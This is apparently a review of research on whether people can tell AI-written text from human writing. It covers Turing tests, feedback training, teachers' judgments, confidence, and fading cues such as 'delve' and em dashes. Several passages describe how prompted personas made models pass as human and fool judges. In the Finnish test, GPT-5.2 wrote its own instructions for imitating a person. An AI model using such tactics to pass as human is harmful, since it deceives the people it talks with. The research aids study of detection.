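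In two further experiments, 905 other people read both kinds of story and guessed whether a human or AI wrote each one. They guessed correctly about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Sears and Weisberg conclude that people did no better than chance. But if each guess was a choice between human and AI, 40% would be clearly below chance for a group of more than about 100 people. Those readers may have mistaken a sign of one source for a sign of the other, as the poetry readers did.

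Sears and Weisberg's explanation resembles Porter and Machery's. AI stories tend to be clear and direct and to spell out their themes, while human stories leave more for the reader to infer. But with only three stories of each kind, the preference could depend heavily on which stories were chosen, and other experiments found the opposite preference. Chu and Liu's Down To Earth describes work in which more than 2,000 people read stories by people and by ChatGPT. In three experiments, readers generally found the human stories more absorbing, whichever label the stories carried.

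Labeling a text as AI-written has a more consistent effect than readers' preference between AI and human writing. Chu and Liu found that calling a story AI-written made it less appealing. In an experiment by Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, 556 people compared pieces written in particular styles and rated the same text differently depending on who they thought had written it (Princeton CDH, 2025).

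The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on a blog with eight stories of about 350 words, some by AI and some by award-winning writers. Readers couldn't reliably tell the two apart and preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because anyone could take part, but the human writers were accomplished professionals.

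### When good writing looks like a machine's

People sometimes attribute the better text to AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), people compared short explanations of why an action was right or wrong, one by a person and one by AI. They didn't yet know that AI was involved, and only 2.5% suspected it. Most thought that undergraduates had written all the answers. They rated the AI answers higher on nearly every quality they were asked about. When they then learned that AI had written some of the answers, they identified the AI answers more often than chance. The researchers suggest that people may have recognized the AI answers by their higher quality.

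Quality is as ambiguous a cue as a spelling mistake. Judges will assume a person wrote a moving poem if they expect machines to be shallow, or that a machine wrote a tidy argument if they expect undergraduates to ramble. Whether these judges are right depends on how good the human texts are, which they often have to guess.

Readers who know literature well might be harder to fool, because they don't mistake difficulty for incoherence, but the evidence for this is weak. The two expert poets in Ramos's review may have been lucky, and the judge who did so well on stories in Russell and colleagues' pilot was experienced with AI writing, not with literature.

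*Bot or not* points to the same kind of expertise. Readers who said they knew a lot about AI did better than others, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Self-reported knowledge of fiction is a weak measure of literary skill, so a good editor or critic might still succeed. But the result suggests that enjoying novels is poor preparation. Keen readers have learned to recognise good fiction, which doesn't help them identify ChatGPT's stories unless they also know what those are like, and many readers now prefer ChatGPT's stories.

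## Personal detail, emotion and tone of certainty

Judges also look for signs that a person wrote the text, such as personal history, emotions like annoyance, and certainty about some things but not others. Turing tests provide the best evidence on these cues because judges can ask for a memory or make a joke and see how the other party responds.

### Turing tests with and without a persona

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 402 judges each chatted for up to five minutes with one partner, which was either a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that runs on simple keyword rules. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%.

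The paper's title is stronger than its results support. Judges called GPT-4 an AI in 46% of games and real people an AI in 33%. They could therefore tell the two apart a little (d′ of about 0.34), but they leaned towards answering "human".

Jones and Bergen told both GPT models to adopt a persona that was young, sassy and blunt, typed mostly in lower case, and swore now and then. This test had no GPT model without a persona, so it can't show how much the persona helped.

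The later split-screen test with 1,023 games can. Its journal version is Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. They told some of them to do so as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The journal version also adds a test in which every game lasted 15 minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the AI as the human:

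| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
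| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups in the five-minute test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it. The formula for pairs converts these rates to a d′ of about −0.9 with the persona and 0.5 without. Besides hiding signs of a machine, the persona gave judges signs that they took for human, and real people showed fewer of them.

GPT-4.5 played an introverted 19-year-old, which gave it an advantage because Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The human partners got no such coaching. The researchers suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the same persona.

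In the 15-minute games, judges still did no better than chance against either model with a persona, even though they exchanged a median of 22 messages with each partner, compared with 8 in the shorter games. GPT-5's 59% is only just significantly above 50%.

The persona's messages still showed signs that a model had written them. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The original judges had been right on about 69% of these pairs when the model had no persona and 40% when it had one. Claude Opus 4.6, judging from the transcripts, fell from 96% to 59%. GPTZero, a detector that measures how predictable the words are, was right 89% of the time overall, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. A persona seems to change what readers notice much more than it changes the statistical patterns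 of the text.

### What judges asked about and what they went by

Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute split-screen games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

The reasons for their verdicts show a similar preference:

- In a public test that Jones and Bergen ran in 2023, 35% of the reasons concerned linguistic style and 27% social and emotional traits, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026).
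- In the 2024 test, 43% concerned style, 24% social and emotional traits, and 10% knowledge and reasoning.
- In the split-screen games, 27% concerned style and 23% the way the conversation went, for example that a partner kept avoiding questions.

These percentages are not good evidence of a trend, because when two people sorted the same reasons from the 2024 test, only about half of their labels matched. The style category also overlaps with emotion, since the 2024 scheme counted tone as style and humour as a social trait.

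### Lived experience

People take a specific memory as a sign of a human author. In the online profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied, judges were more likely to answer "human" when a profile used words about family or was written in the first person, though neither cue was clearly associated with whether a human had written it. In a conversation, the judge can ask for more detail, which should make a memory harder to invent.

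Asking about human experiences may have helped judges tell AI from humans for a while. In the 2024 test, judges who did this were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% across all games. In the split-screen test a year later, such questions were among the least effective, along with questions about the weather. Jones and Bergen point out that models have learned from a lot of writing about what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on one's face.

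Some of the change may be because ELIZA was the partner in a quarter of the 2024 games but in only 13% of the split-screen games. ELIZA can't describe a childhood, so a question about one should expose it quickly.

Evidence from Finland is slightly more favourable to this cue. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 people questioned a Finnish person and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 side by side. After each pair of answers, they judged which was human and gave a reason. They based 73 of their 178 verdicts on signs of a personal self, such as memories, feelings, tastes and routines. Among those 73, the share of correct verdicts was 14 percentage points higher than the share of wrong ones. That is better than they did with other cues on average, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

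Judges did much worse when they based their verdicts on language. Wrong verdicts then outnumbered correct ones by 35 points, mostly because judges thought a model couldn't write colloquial Finnish. Of the 23 verdicts that cited colloquial language, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided.

The two cues can conflict. In one of those exchanges, a judge asked what advice each partner would give to their 10-year-old self. One said in slangy Finnish not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge chose the slangy answer as the human one, although the other was more specific.

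The students in the split-screen test attended the same university, so they could test each other's local knowledge by asking about campus slang or places to eat lunch. They judged better than the online workers, but apparently not because of such questions, since they did better with nearly every strategy. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time. The researchers had put current course offerings in the model's instructions, and a real impostor could do the same.

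Judges who look for personal detail can also mistake a person for an AI when the person gives none. One judge in the 2024 test called a real person an AI partly because the person "wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up", though many people would refuse to tell a stranger that.

A personal memory is much better evidence of who is writing if the judge can check it. *Who are you?* describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which people tried to tell someone they knew from an impostor. The rules banned questions such as what the judge had given the person for their last birthday, because one answer would have been enough to identify them. Players still said biographical facts were among the cues they used.

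In one experiment, a model used ten years of a researcher's private messages to imitate that researcher. Friends and colleagues picked the real person over the model in 13 of 20 rounds. This doesn't differ significantly from chance, but with so few rounds the true rate could be from about 43% to 82%. The same paper describes a similar experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations built from a volunteer's messages fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances. Strangers can judge only whether the personal details sound plausible, and models are good at producing plausible details.

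Models may still describe some experiences badly. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Probably only another climber would notice. In the Finnish test, judges who looked for first-hand physical experience were right as often as they were wrong, though this is based on only 14 verdicts.

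### Emotional tone

Judges expect a machine to be polite and a bit flat. Some took ELIZA for a person because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. ELIZA's rules often produce replies that don't fit the question, which can look like sarcasm or rudeness to someone expecting a helpful assistant.

But too much informality can also make judges suspect an AI. In the 2024 test, the most frequent reasons for calling a partner an AI were that it seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal, or lacked personality. These reasons come from games with real people as well as with the GPT models, so some of the people apparently also seemed forced or too informal.

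People have some reason to expect chatbots to be polite. Developers train them to be helpful, and models without a persona did badly in a Turing test, even though their prompts said they were in one. Judges picked GPT-4o as the human no more often than they picked ELIZA. The persona changed both vocabulary and manner, so its success may not be due to its personality alone. To measure the effect of humour or irritation, an experiment would have to add only that trait.

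Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models can show the same "tone, directness, humor and fallibility" as people when given suitable prompts. Benjamin Bergen adds that models may be less able to work out on their own what would make them seem human.

The Finnish test suggests that this limit is already weakening. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it for instructions for a convincing imitator. It suggested playing a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, hesitates, jokes, and is sometimes sarcastic or evasive. The researchers used these instructions and added only a target length, matched to the human's answer. At the end of the games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With a sample this small, Finnish judges' true accuracy could still be as high as two-thirds,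 but the model clearly supplied much of the guidance needed for the imitation.

### Warmth, and what happens when people know the source

Several studies show that readers find AI replies warmer than human ones, which suggests that warmth is not a sign of a human author. One is *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, whose title states its main result. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people received replies written by a human or an AI, sometimes with a false label, and rated how heard they felt.

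People generally rated the AI replies as more supportive and responsive, but they felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied, regardless of who wrote the reply. When the labels were accurate, AI and human replies were rated equally, so the benefit of the AI's better wording must have been about as large as the penalty for its label.

People can still find an AI's wording appealing when they know an AI wrote it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants rated the AI's empathy higher but preferred to receive empathy from a human. They seem to want more than good wording from a sympathetic reply, perhaps the knowledge that somebody took the trouble to write it.

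These ratings don't directly measure how people judge authorship, because the participants didn't guess who had written the replies, but they do bear on whether warmth is a valid cue. An unusually patient and understanding unlabelled reply to someone's troubles is, if anything, a reason to suspect an AI. A judge who thinks machines can't sound caring will draw the opposite conclusion, as readers of poetry may have done when they attributed the poems they enjoyed to people. GPT-5.2's own instructions for the Finnish test also included a warning against constant friendly validation, which implies that too much warmth is a giveaway.

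### Why an emotion on request is weak evidence

As with spelling mistakes, whether an emotion suggests a human or an AI author depends on how often it appears in each kind of text. People can ask a model to express an emotion, so how often it appears in AI text depends on how many people ask for it.

Suppose half of a judge's chat partners are human, and 20% of the humans get irritated during the chat. A chatbot with its default manner gets irritated 2% of the time, and one that someone has told to be irritable does so 60% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values:

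| AI partners told to be irritable | AI partners that get irritated | Chance that an irritated partner is human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 91% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 72% |
| 30% | 19.4% | 51% |
| All | 60% | 25% |

The cue is excellent in the first row and useless in the third, though the humans are the same in both. In the last row it leads to the wrong answer, which is roughly what happened to judges who faced GPT-4.5 with its persona.

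A judge can't tell from the conversation whether someone asked the chatbot to show emotion. Someone who pastes a chatbot's default answer into a form probably didn't, so an irritable answer there is still decent evidence that a human wrote it. But a scammer who wants to pass for a person has good reason to ask for emotion. Emotional cues are therefore least reliable when someone is trying to hide the AI, which is also when mistakes do the most harm.

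The same argument applies to anecdotes, but not to a memory that the judge can check. Anyone can ask a model to describe a happy childhood, but finding out what a particular friend gave someone for their birthday requires access to private information.

### Hedging, balance and confident conclusions

How certain a text sounds is the least tested of these cues. None of the Turing tests above varied it separately. Zhao and colleagues' 12 features include no measure of hedging (softening a claim with words such as "perhaps" or "may"), and neither do the 15 in Jakesch and colleagues' main regressions. The evidence in these studies is indirect and mixed, partly because "certainty" covers several habits that don't necessarily occur together.

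Admitting ignorance is the cue with the best evidence. In the split-screen games, verdicts that cited a partner's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge reasoned that the partner hadn't known something any AI should know. This makes sense because chatbots are trained on text about nearly everything and tend to answer, while people often don't know the answer. The judges in the 2024 test cited both too much knowledge and too little.

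A language model can easily feign ignorance. In 2024, Jones and Bergen told their GPT models to be bad at maths and willing to admit what they didn't know. They also delayed each message in proportion to its length, to imitate typing. One judge decided that GPT-4 was human because it seemed to take a while to look up Addis Ababa.

A writer can set out both sides of a question with complete assurance, as chatbots have a reputation for doing, so balance is different from uncertainty. The instructions GPT-5.2 wrote for the Finnish test included avoiding overly balanced and analytical argument and sometimes being unsure. This shows what the model associates with chatbots, presumably from what people have written about them, but not how often models argue this way or whether judges would have noticed. Balance is also normal in some human writing, including the news articles that inexperienced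 judges in Russell and colleagues' study mistook for AI text.

Confident endings also seem to suggest AI, since Russell and colleagues' experienced judges named neat, optimistic conclusions among their clues. A judge might therefore suspect one article because its claims are noncommittal and another because its conclusion is too neat. A single article can easily have both traits, so a simple rule that AI text sounds too sure, or not sure enough, would miss one of them.

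Judges' explanations about tone need checking against their verdicts, at least when the judge is a language model. GPT-5 also acted as a judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. In its explanations, it described an analytical tone as a sign of AI, but it tended to judge the more analytical answer human. It also described detail as a sign of AI, but in its verdicts it treated detail as a sign of a human writer. Of the 12 features, analytical tone is the closest to certainty, though the two are not the same.

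Researchers could test hedging the same way as typos, by adding or removing words like "perhaps" and checking whether readers' verdicts change. They would also need to count hedges separately for each genre, because "may" is conventional in scientific writing but probably expresses real doubt in a restaurant review.

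## Feedback, training and misplaced confidence

People who mistake a sign of human writing for a sign of AI writing, or the reverse, will probably keep doing so until someone points out their mistakes, which rarely happens outside experiments. For example, a teacher who decides that a student wrote an essay without help usually never finds out if that was correct.

### An experiment with and without feedback

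In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Jiří Milička, Anna Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether people get better at spotting AI text when they see the right answer after each verdict. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of texts from a collection of Czech writing and speech, including fiction, blogs and conversations, and asked it to continue each one in the same manner and style. Then they cut the model's continuation and the author's own to about 100 words each and removed the formatting. This produced 672 pairs, each with a human and an AI text on similar subjects.

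The judges were 254 native speakers of Czech with an average age of 24. Each read 17 random pairs of texts and said, for each pair, which text was easier to read, which one a person had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. About half the judges, chosen at random, saw the correct answer after each pair. The others learned their results only at the end. Nobody told either group what to look for.

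The judges with feedback were right 65.1% of the time and those without it 55.4%. The 95% confidence intervals, 62.4–67.8% and 52.0–58.7%, don't overlap.

These averages understate what people learned, because they include the first few pairs. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial. If that trend was steady, accuracy rose from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. This is a rough estimate, since results varied a lot from trial to trial. The group without feedback didn't improve. A few of its members were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they stuck to a bad strategy, and nobody in the feedback group did that.

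### Mistaking readable text for human text

Both groups found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that a person had written the easier text. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times higher when a judge found the human text easier than when they found the AI text easier. With feedback, the odds were 3.4 times higher.

Combining these ratios with each group's overall accuracy gives approximate accuracies for the two situations:

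| Text the judge found easier to read | Accuracy without feedback | Accuracy with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The human text | 85% | 82% |
| The AI text | 43% | 58% |

So nearly all the benefit of feedback came from pairs in which the AI text was easier to read. By the same estimate, judges without feedback attributed the easier text to a person in about 65% of pairs, and judges with feedback did so in about 54%. Feedback mostly removed this tendency, but it didn't teach people to do the opposite. Always picking the harder text as the human one would have worked better, giving the right answer about 70% of the time.

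Porter and Machery suggested that readers of poetry make the same mistake, but in their experiments different people rated the poems and guessed who wrote them. Here the same people did both, answering the readability question first, so the link between the two judgments is much clearer.

### Expecting AI to write like an official

Milička and colleagues also measured the style of each text, using 121 linguistic features that they combined into eight scales. Without feedback, people did better when the AI text differed from the human one in any of these ways:

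- It was more static, with more nouns and fewer verbs.
- It seemed more prepared, like a formal document and unlike spontaneous speech.
- Its sentences were more closely connected.
- It covered a wider range of topics.

People apparently expected a chatbot to write like an administrator or a scientist. They were good at telling its text from human text when it wrote that way, and worse when the human text was stiffer.

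None of these four differences had a significant effect in the feedback group, and Milička and colleagues conclude that feedback taught people to rely less on such expectations. The evidence for this is weaker than for readability. The estimated effect of static prose fell by about 70%, but the effect of prepared prose fell by only about 15% and stopped being significant mainly because the estimate for the feedback group was less precise.

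In the group without feedback, people who agreed more strongly that AI writes grammatically were more accurate. This prior belief seems to have helped because GPT-4o's Czech was mostly correct, so someone who expected mistakes would have looked for the wrong thing.

### Training that changed little

Earlier attempts to teach people were less successful. After Clark and colleagues found that people couldn't distinguish GPT-3's texts from human ones, they recruited 1,170 more people and gave each of them one of three short lessons:

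- The instructions explained that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues, while grammar, spelling and style could be misleading.
- The examples were three practice texts. After each guess, the person saw the right answer and an explanation of what gave the text away.
- The comparison used the same three texts, but showed each one next to a text from the other source that began with the same prompt.

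Everyone then judged five texts one at a time, as the untrained group had done:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers given as "definitely" human or machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 53% |

Only the examples improved accuracy significantly, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The examples affected how people judged more than how accurate they were. In a sample of explanations, comments about content rose from 25% to 50%. People also became less biased towards answering "human", which they did for 56% of texts, down from 65%. But their d′, a measure of how well they could tell AI text from human text, was still only about 0.25.

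Practice alone doesn't seem to help much. Kalashnikova and colleagues found an improvement of 0.1–0.2%, which they call practically negligible, although their judges averaged 37 usable verdicts each. Loth and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the first 15–20 news fragments and fell after about 30, which they attribute to learning followed by fatigue. Nearly all their fragments came from AI, though, so people could have become more accurate just by growing more suspicious.

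### Why feedback helps in some experiments

Immediate feedback isn't enough on its own. It made no significant difference when Jakesch and colleagues tried it with freelancers' profiles, most likely because those profiles offered little to learn. Feedback can help judges use cues better, but it can't make the cues more valid. Even judges who made perfect use of the features the study measured would have been right only about 62% of the time, compared with about 70% for readability alone in the Czech pairs.

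Clark and colleagues had a similar problem, because their base version of GPT-3 had little of a chatbot's recognisable style. Teaching people how a model writes can't help them much if its text closely resembles human text.

Pairing may also make feedback more informative. Someone who learns that a single profile came from AI can't tell whether its odd features are typical of AI or of that kind of profile. The Czech judges saw two continuations of the same passage, so many of the differences between the texts came from whether a human or an AI wrote them. But Clark and colleagues' comparison lesson also used pairs and didn't help significantly. It used only three pairs, though, and people then had to judge single texts. The Czech judges got 17 corrections, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half of the experiment.

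No experiment has varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear how much each one matters.

More intensive training seems promising, but the best example is a very small study. In *From Intuition to Calibrated Judgment* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature judged 30 school essays, 24 of them written by AI. Their majority vote was right on 60% of the essays. The students then saw the answers and helped to build a detailed scoring guide based on their mistakes and the national writing standards. With the guide, their majority vote was right on 90% of 30 new essays, and later on all ten essays in a final test.

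Part of this large improvement may be a change in response bias. After the first round, the students knew that most of the essays had come from AI, and they improved mainly by missing fewer of those. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 80% in all three rounds. But the students did learn something, because in the final test they correctly picked out the two human essays among the ten. Someone picking two essays at random would have a 1 in 45 chance of doing that.

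The essays also contained plenty of evidence about whether a person or an AI wrote them. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash each classified 97% of the first 30 correctly without any training for the task. Park and Han's experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answers from the effect of using the scoring guide.

Children may also improve with experience. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle schoolers played a group game where they voted on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote rose by about 21% per round, and the improvement seemed to last into a second day. Some of the increase within a game could have come from seeing more of the same AI's messages rather than getting better at recognising AI in general.

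Advice from a language model can steer people towards the wrong cues. Participants in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judged texts with the help of explanations. They recognised AI texts reliably only when the explanation pointed to signs of AI, but the model that wrote the explanations mostly pointed to signs of a human, whoever had written the text. (Texts that were obviously from AI may have attracted the more useful explanations, so the explanations may not deserve all the credit.)

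### Why some people judge better than others

Chein and colleagues looked for traits that predict who is good at telling AI text from human text. They tested 194 Americans aged 18 to 34 with short news texts and pairs of social media comments. The AI versions came from ChatGPT 3.5.

People differed a lot in how well they could tell AI text from human text. The standard deviation of d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.56 on the news texts, while luck alone would produce about 0.26 with 96 texts per person. The top tenth were right more than 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57%.

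The best predictor was fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chein and colleagues measured it with nine puzzles in which people complete an abstract pattern. Someone who solved about two more puzzles than average had a d′ about 0.17 higher on the news texts and was right about six percentage points more often on the comments. They call this relationship strong, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but fluid intelligence accounts for only about 9% of the variation in d′.

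Empathy had no detectable effect on how well people told AI text from human text. Scores on an attention test were related to accuracy on the comments but not clearly to d′ on the news texts. Familiarity with the material may matter, since the same people had a d′ of 0.54 on general news and 0.21 on science news, but the texts may also have differed in difficulty.

People who used smartphones and social media more were more likely to mistake AI texts for human ones. Their d′ wasn't significantly lower, so they may just have been more inclined to answer "human". Still, there is no sign that their time online had made them better at spotting AI text. People learn little from seeing AI text if nobody tells them which texts came from AI.

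Milička and colleagues likewise found no benefit from using AI more often, in either group. This doesn't necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, whose experienced judges did extremely well without feedback, because those judges wrote or edited with language models and had passed a test to take part. A general question about how often people use AI doesn't distinguish them from someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day. They also read whole articles in English, while the Czech judges read 100-word texts.

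### Teachers, linguists and translators

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Do teachers spot AI?*, tested whether teachers' familiarity with student writing helps them notice an essay that no student wrote. They gave each teacher four English essays on the same topic. German-speaking teenagers had written two of them, one weak and one strong. The researchers asked ChatGPT for the other two, again one weak and one strong.

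The 89 trainee teachers in Germany were guessing. They recognised 45% of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 46% of the student essays. A second experiment had 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America. They recognised 38% of the AI essays and wrongly flagged 27% of the student ones, a d′ of about 0.3. Their results depended heavily on the quality of the essay:

| Essay | Student essays called AI | ChatGPT essays called AI |
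|---|---|---|
| Weak | 17% | 11% |
| Strong | 37% | 64.5% |

The experienced teachers had some ability to recognise the strong AI essay, with a d′ of about 0.7. But they assumed a weak essay must come from a student, and didn't seem to consider that someone could ask ChatGPT to write one badly. Both experiments used the same two AI essays, so other essays might have given quite different results.

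Teachers did better in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays* (Waltzer, Cox and colleagues, 2023). High school teachers picked out ChatGPT's paragraph in 70% of pairs, and high school students in 62%. A score of 70% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single texts, so the task format explains some of the difference from Fleckenstein and colleagues' results. Waltzer and colleagues also corrected the spelling and grammar of the student paragraphs, which removed one possible cue.

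English teachers did no better than maths or history teachers, so knowing the subject didn't seem to be what helped the teachers. The better the student's paragraph, the harder it was to tell from ChatGPT's.

Casal and Kessler's *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (2023) found that expert reviewers in linguistics correctly identified the source of research abstracts only 38.9% of the time. According to SciTechDaily, each of the 72 experts judged four abstracts; none got all four right, and 13% got all four wrong.

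If the experts had guessed at random, four or five would be expected to get everything right and as many to get everything wrong. So they weren't just guessing. They probably shared some mistaken ideas about how AI writes, although a few unusual abstracts could also have misled many of them.

More recent work with translators found large differences between individuals. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by GPT-4o and one by a human. The average ratings didn't clearly separate the AI stories from the human one, but 16.2% of the translators told them apart, more than chance would explain.

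Professional language expertise is therefore a poor substitute for knowing how language models write. Even Park and Han's three students, who had studied Korean language and literature, initially scored 47%, 50% and 80% on essays that were mostly AI-written.

### How well people know when they are right

People's modest accuracy would matter less if they knew which of their judgments to trust. A teacher, for example, could act on those and ignore the rest.

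Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. When well-calibrated people say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. But confidence can be well calibrated on average and still not help identify which verdicts are wrong. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence is the same whether they are right or wrong.

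Teachers were overconfident in a study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, which had them state their confidence on a scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100%. Trainee teachers averaged about 77% confidence and 49% accuracy, and experienced teachers about 80% confidence and 55% accuracy. The scale exaggerates this gap somewhat, because a teacher who was guessing could report more than 50% confidence but not less. Teachers were also no more confident about their correct verdicts than about their wrong ones.

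They were less confident when they answered "AI". For the experienced teachers, this caution was misplaced, because their "AI" answers were right about 58% of the time and their "student" answers about 54%.

Waltzer and colleagues asked people about their confidence before the test, after each pair and at the end, and none of the answers predicted accuracy. Each person judged only six pairs, so individual scores are too noisy for the answers from before the test and at the end to be very informative. The answers after each pair are better evidence because they cover more than 1,200 verdicts.

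In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people were also overconfident about which product reviews were real, and their confidence did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. They became slightly more accurate during the task without any feedback, while their confidence steadily fell. Clark and colleagues' examples, by contrast, raised "definitely" answers by about 14 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.

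The Czech judges who received no feedback were right less often when they were more confident. Each step up the seven-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.87. The odds at the highest confidence were therefore less than half those at the lowest, and judges who were completely sure of an answer were right less than half the time.

Reading a cue backwards can produce this pattern. Suppose a judge believes that people write more readably than AI, when the opposite is true. If one text is only slightly easier to read than the other, the judge will be unsure. If it is much easier to read, the judge will be confident that a person wrote it, but the large difference is also stronger evidence that AI did. The judge's most confident verdicts are therefore the most likely to be wrong.

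Readability can't be the whole explanation, though. Milička and colleagues' analysis controlled for which text each judge found easier to read, and higher confidence still went with lower accuracy. Judges may have mistaken other signs of AI text for signs of human text, and vice versa. Or the analysis may have missed some of readability's effect because it recorded only which text was easier, not by how much.

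With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 9% with each step up the confidence scale. That increase isn't statistically significant, so we can't yet say that these judges' confidence had become a reliable guide to accuracy. But the link between confidence and accuracy clearly differed between the two groups, by about three times the standard error of the difference. Feedback hardly changed average confidence (4.2 with feedback, 4.3 without), but it made people less likely to be sure of wrong answers.

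## How cues go out of date and who is wrongly suspected

A cue's validity can change because both AI writing and human writing change. Developers release models without the patterns readers have learned to look for. Writers who use AI delete phrases they think will give them away, or tell the model not to use those phrases. Both practices make the cue rarer in AI text. People who read a lot of AI text may also start to write like it, which would make the cue more common in human text.

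If a word appears in 20% of AI texts and 1% of human texts, seeing it multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 20. If its frequency then falls to 5% in AI texts and rises to 2% in human texts, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 2.5. A reader who learned the cue before the change would still treat it as strong evidence.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The share of publications containing "delve" in Scopus, a database of research literature, rose by 1,582% between 2022 and 2024, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025).

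*Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracked abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, and found that "delve" peaked between January and March 2024. Well-known AI words as a group became less frequent from April, soon after researchers drew attention to them. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports that in journals from the publisher MDPI, "delve" appeared in 0.2% of abstracts in 2023, 0.3% in 2024 and 0.1% in 2025.

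Few words rose and then dropped. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers and found that after 2022, 796 words surged and only 71 followed this pattern. In the MDPI abstracts, "underscore" kept rising, from 0.1% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2024 and 2.5% in 2025.

"Delve", the most notorious word, therefore lost its value as a cue first, and by 2025 it was a weaker cue than "underscore" in MDPI abstracts. About 64% of the 2025 abstracts with "delve" wouldn't have contained it if authors had kept to their 2021 habits, compared with 97% of those with "underscore".

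Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline of "delve" to both model updates and public awareness. We can't separate the two causes by looking at finished papers, because the word is missing whether the model never wrote it or the author deleted it. The timing of the decline on arXiv suggests that authors were deleting it. But "underscores" was also on Kobak and colleagues' list, and hardly anyone seems to have removed it.

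People may also be adopting the words that language models favour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites research by Yakura and colleagues in which people became more likely to use such words, including "delve".

### The dash

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. Some of the results:

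| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 on average, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12 |

The three OpenAI models are listed in order of release, so the em dash cue became stronger and then nearly disappeared within one company's products. In this small sample, GPT-5.4 used fewer em dashes than the average human essay, and the human essay with the most em dashes had more than any model's average.

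The prompt also affects how often a model uses em dashes. When Freeburg asked for plain paragraphs without Markdown formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 0.19 em dashes per 1,000 words, although the request didn't mention dashes. GPT-4.1 still used 9.10. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes when users told it to. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*, this works reliably only if users put the instruction in their settings.

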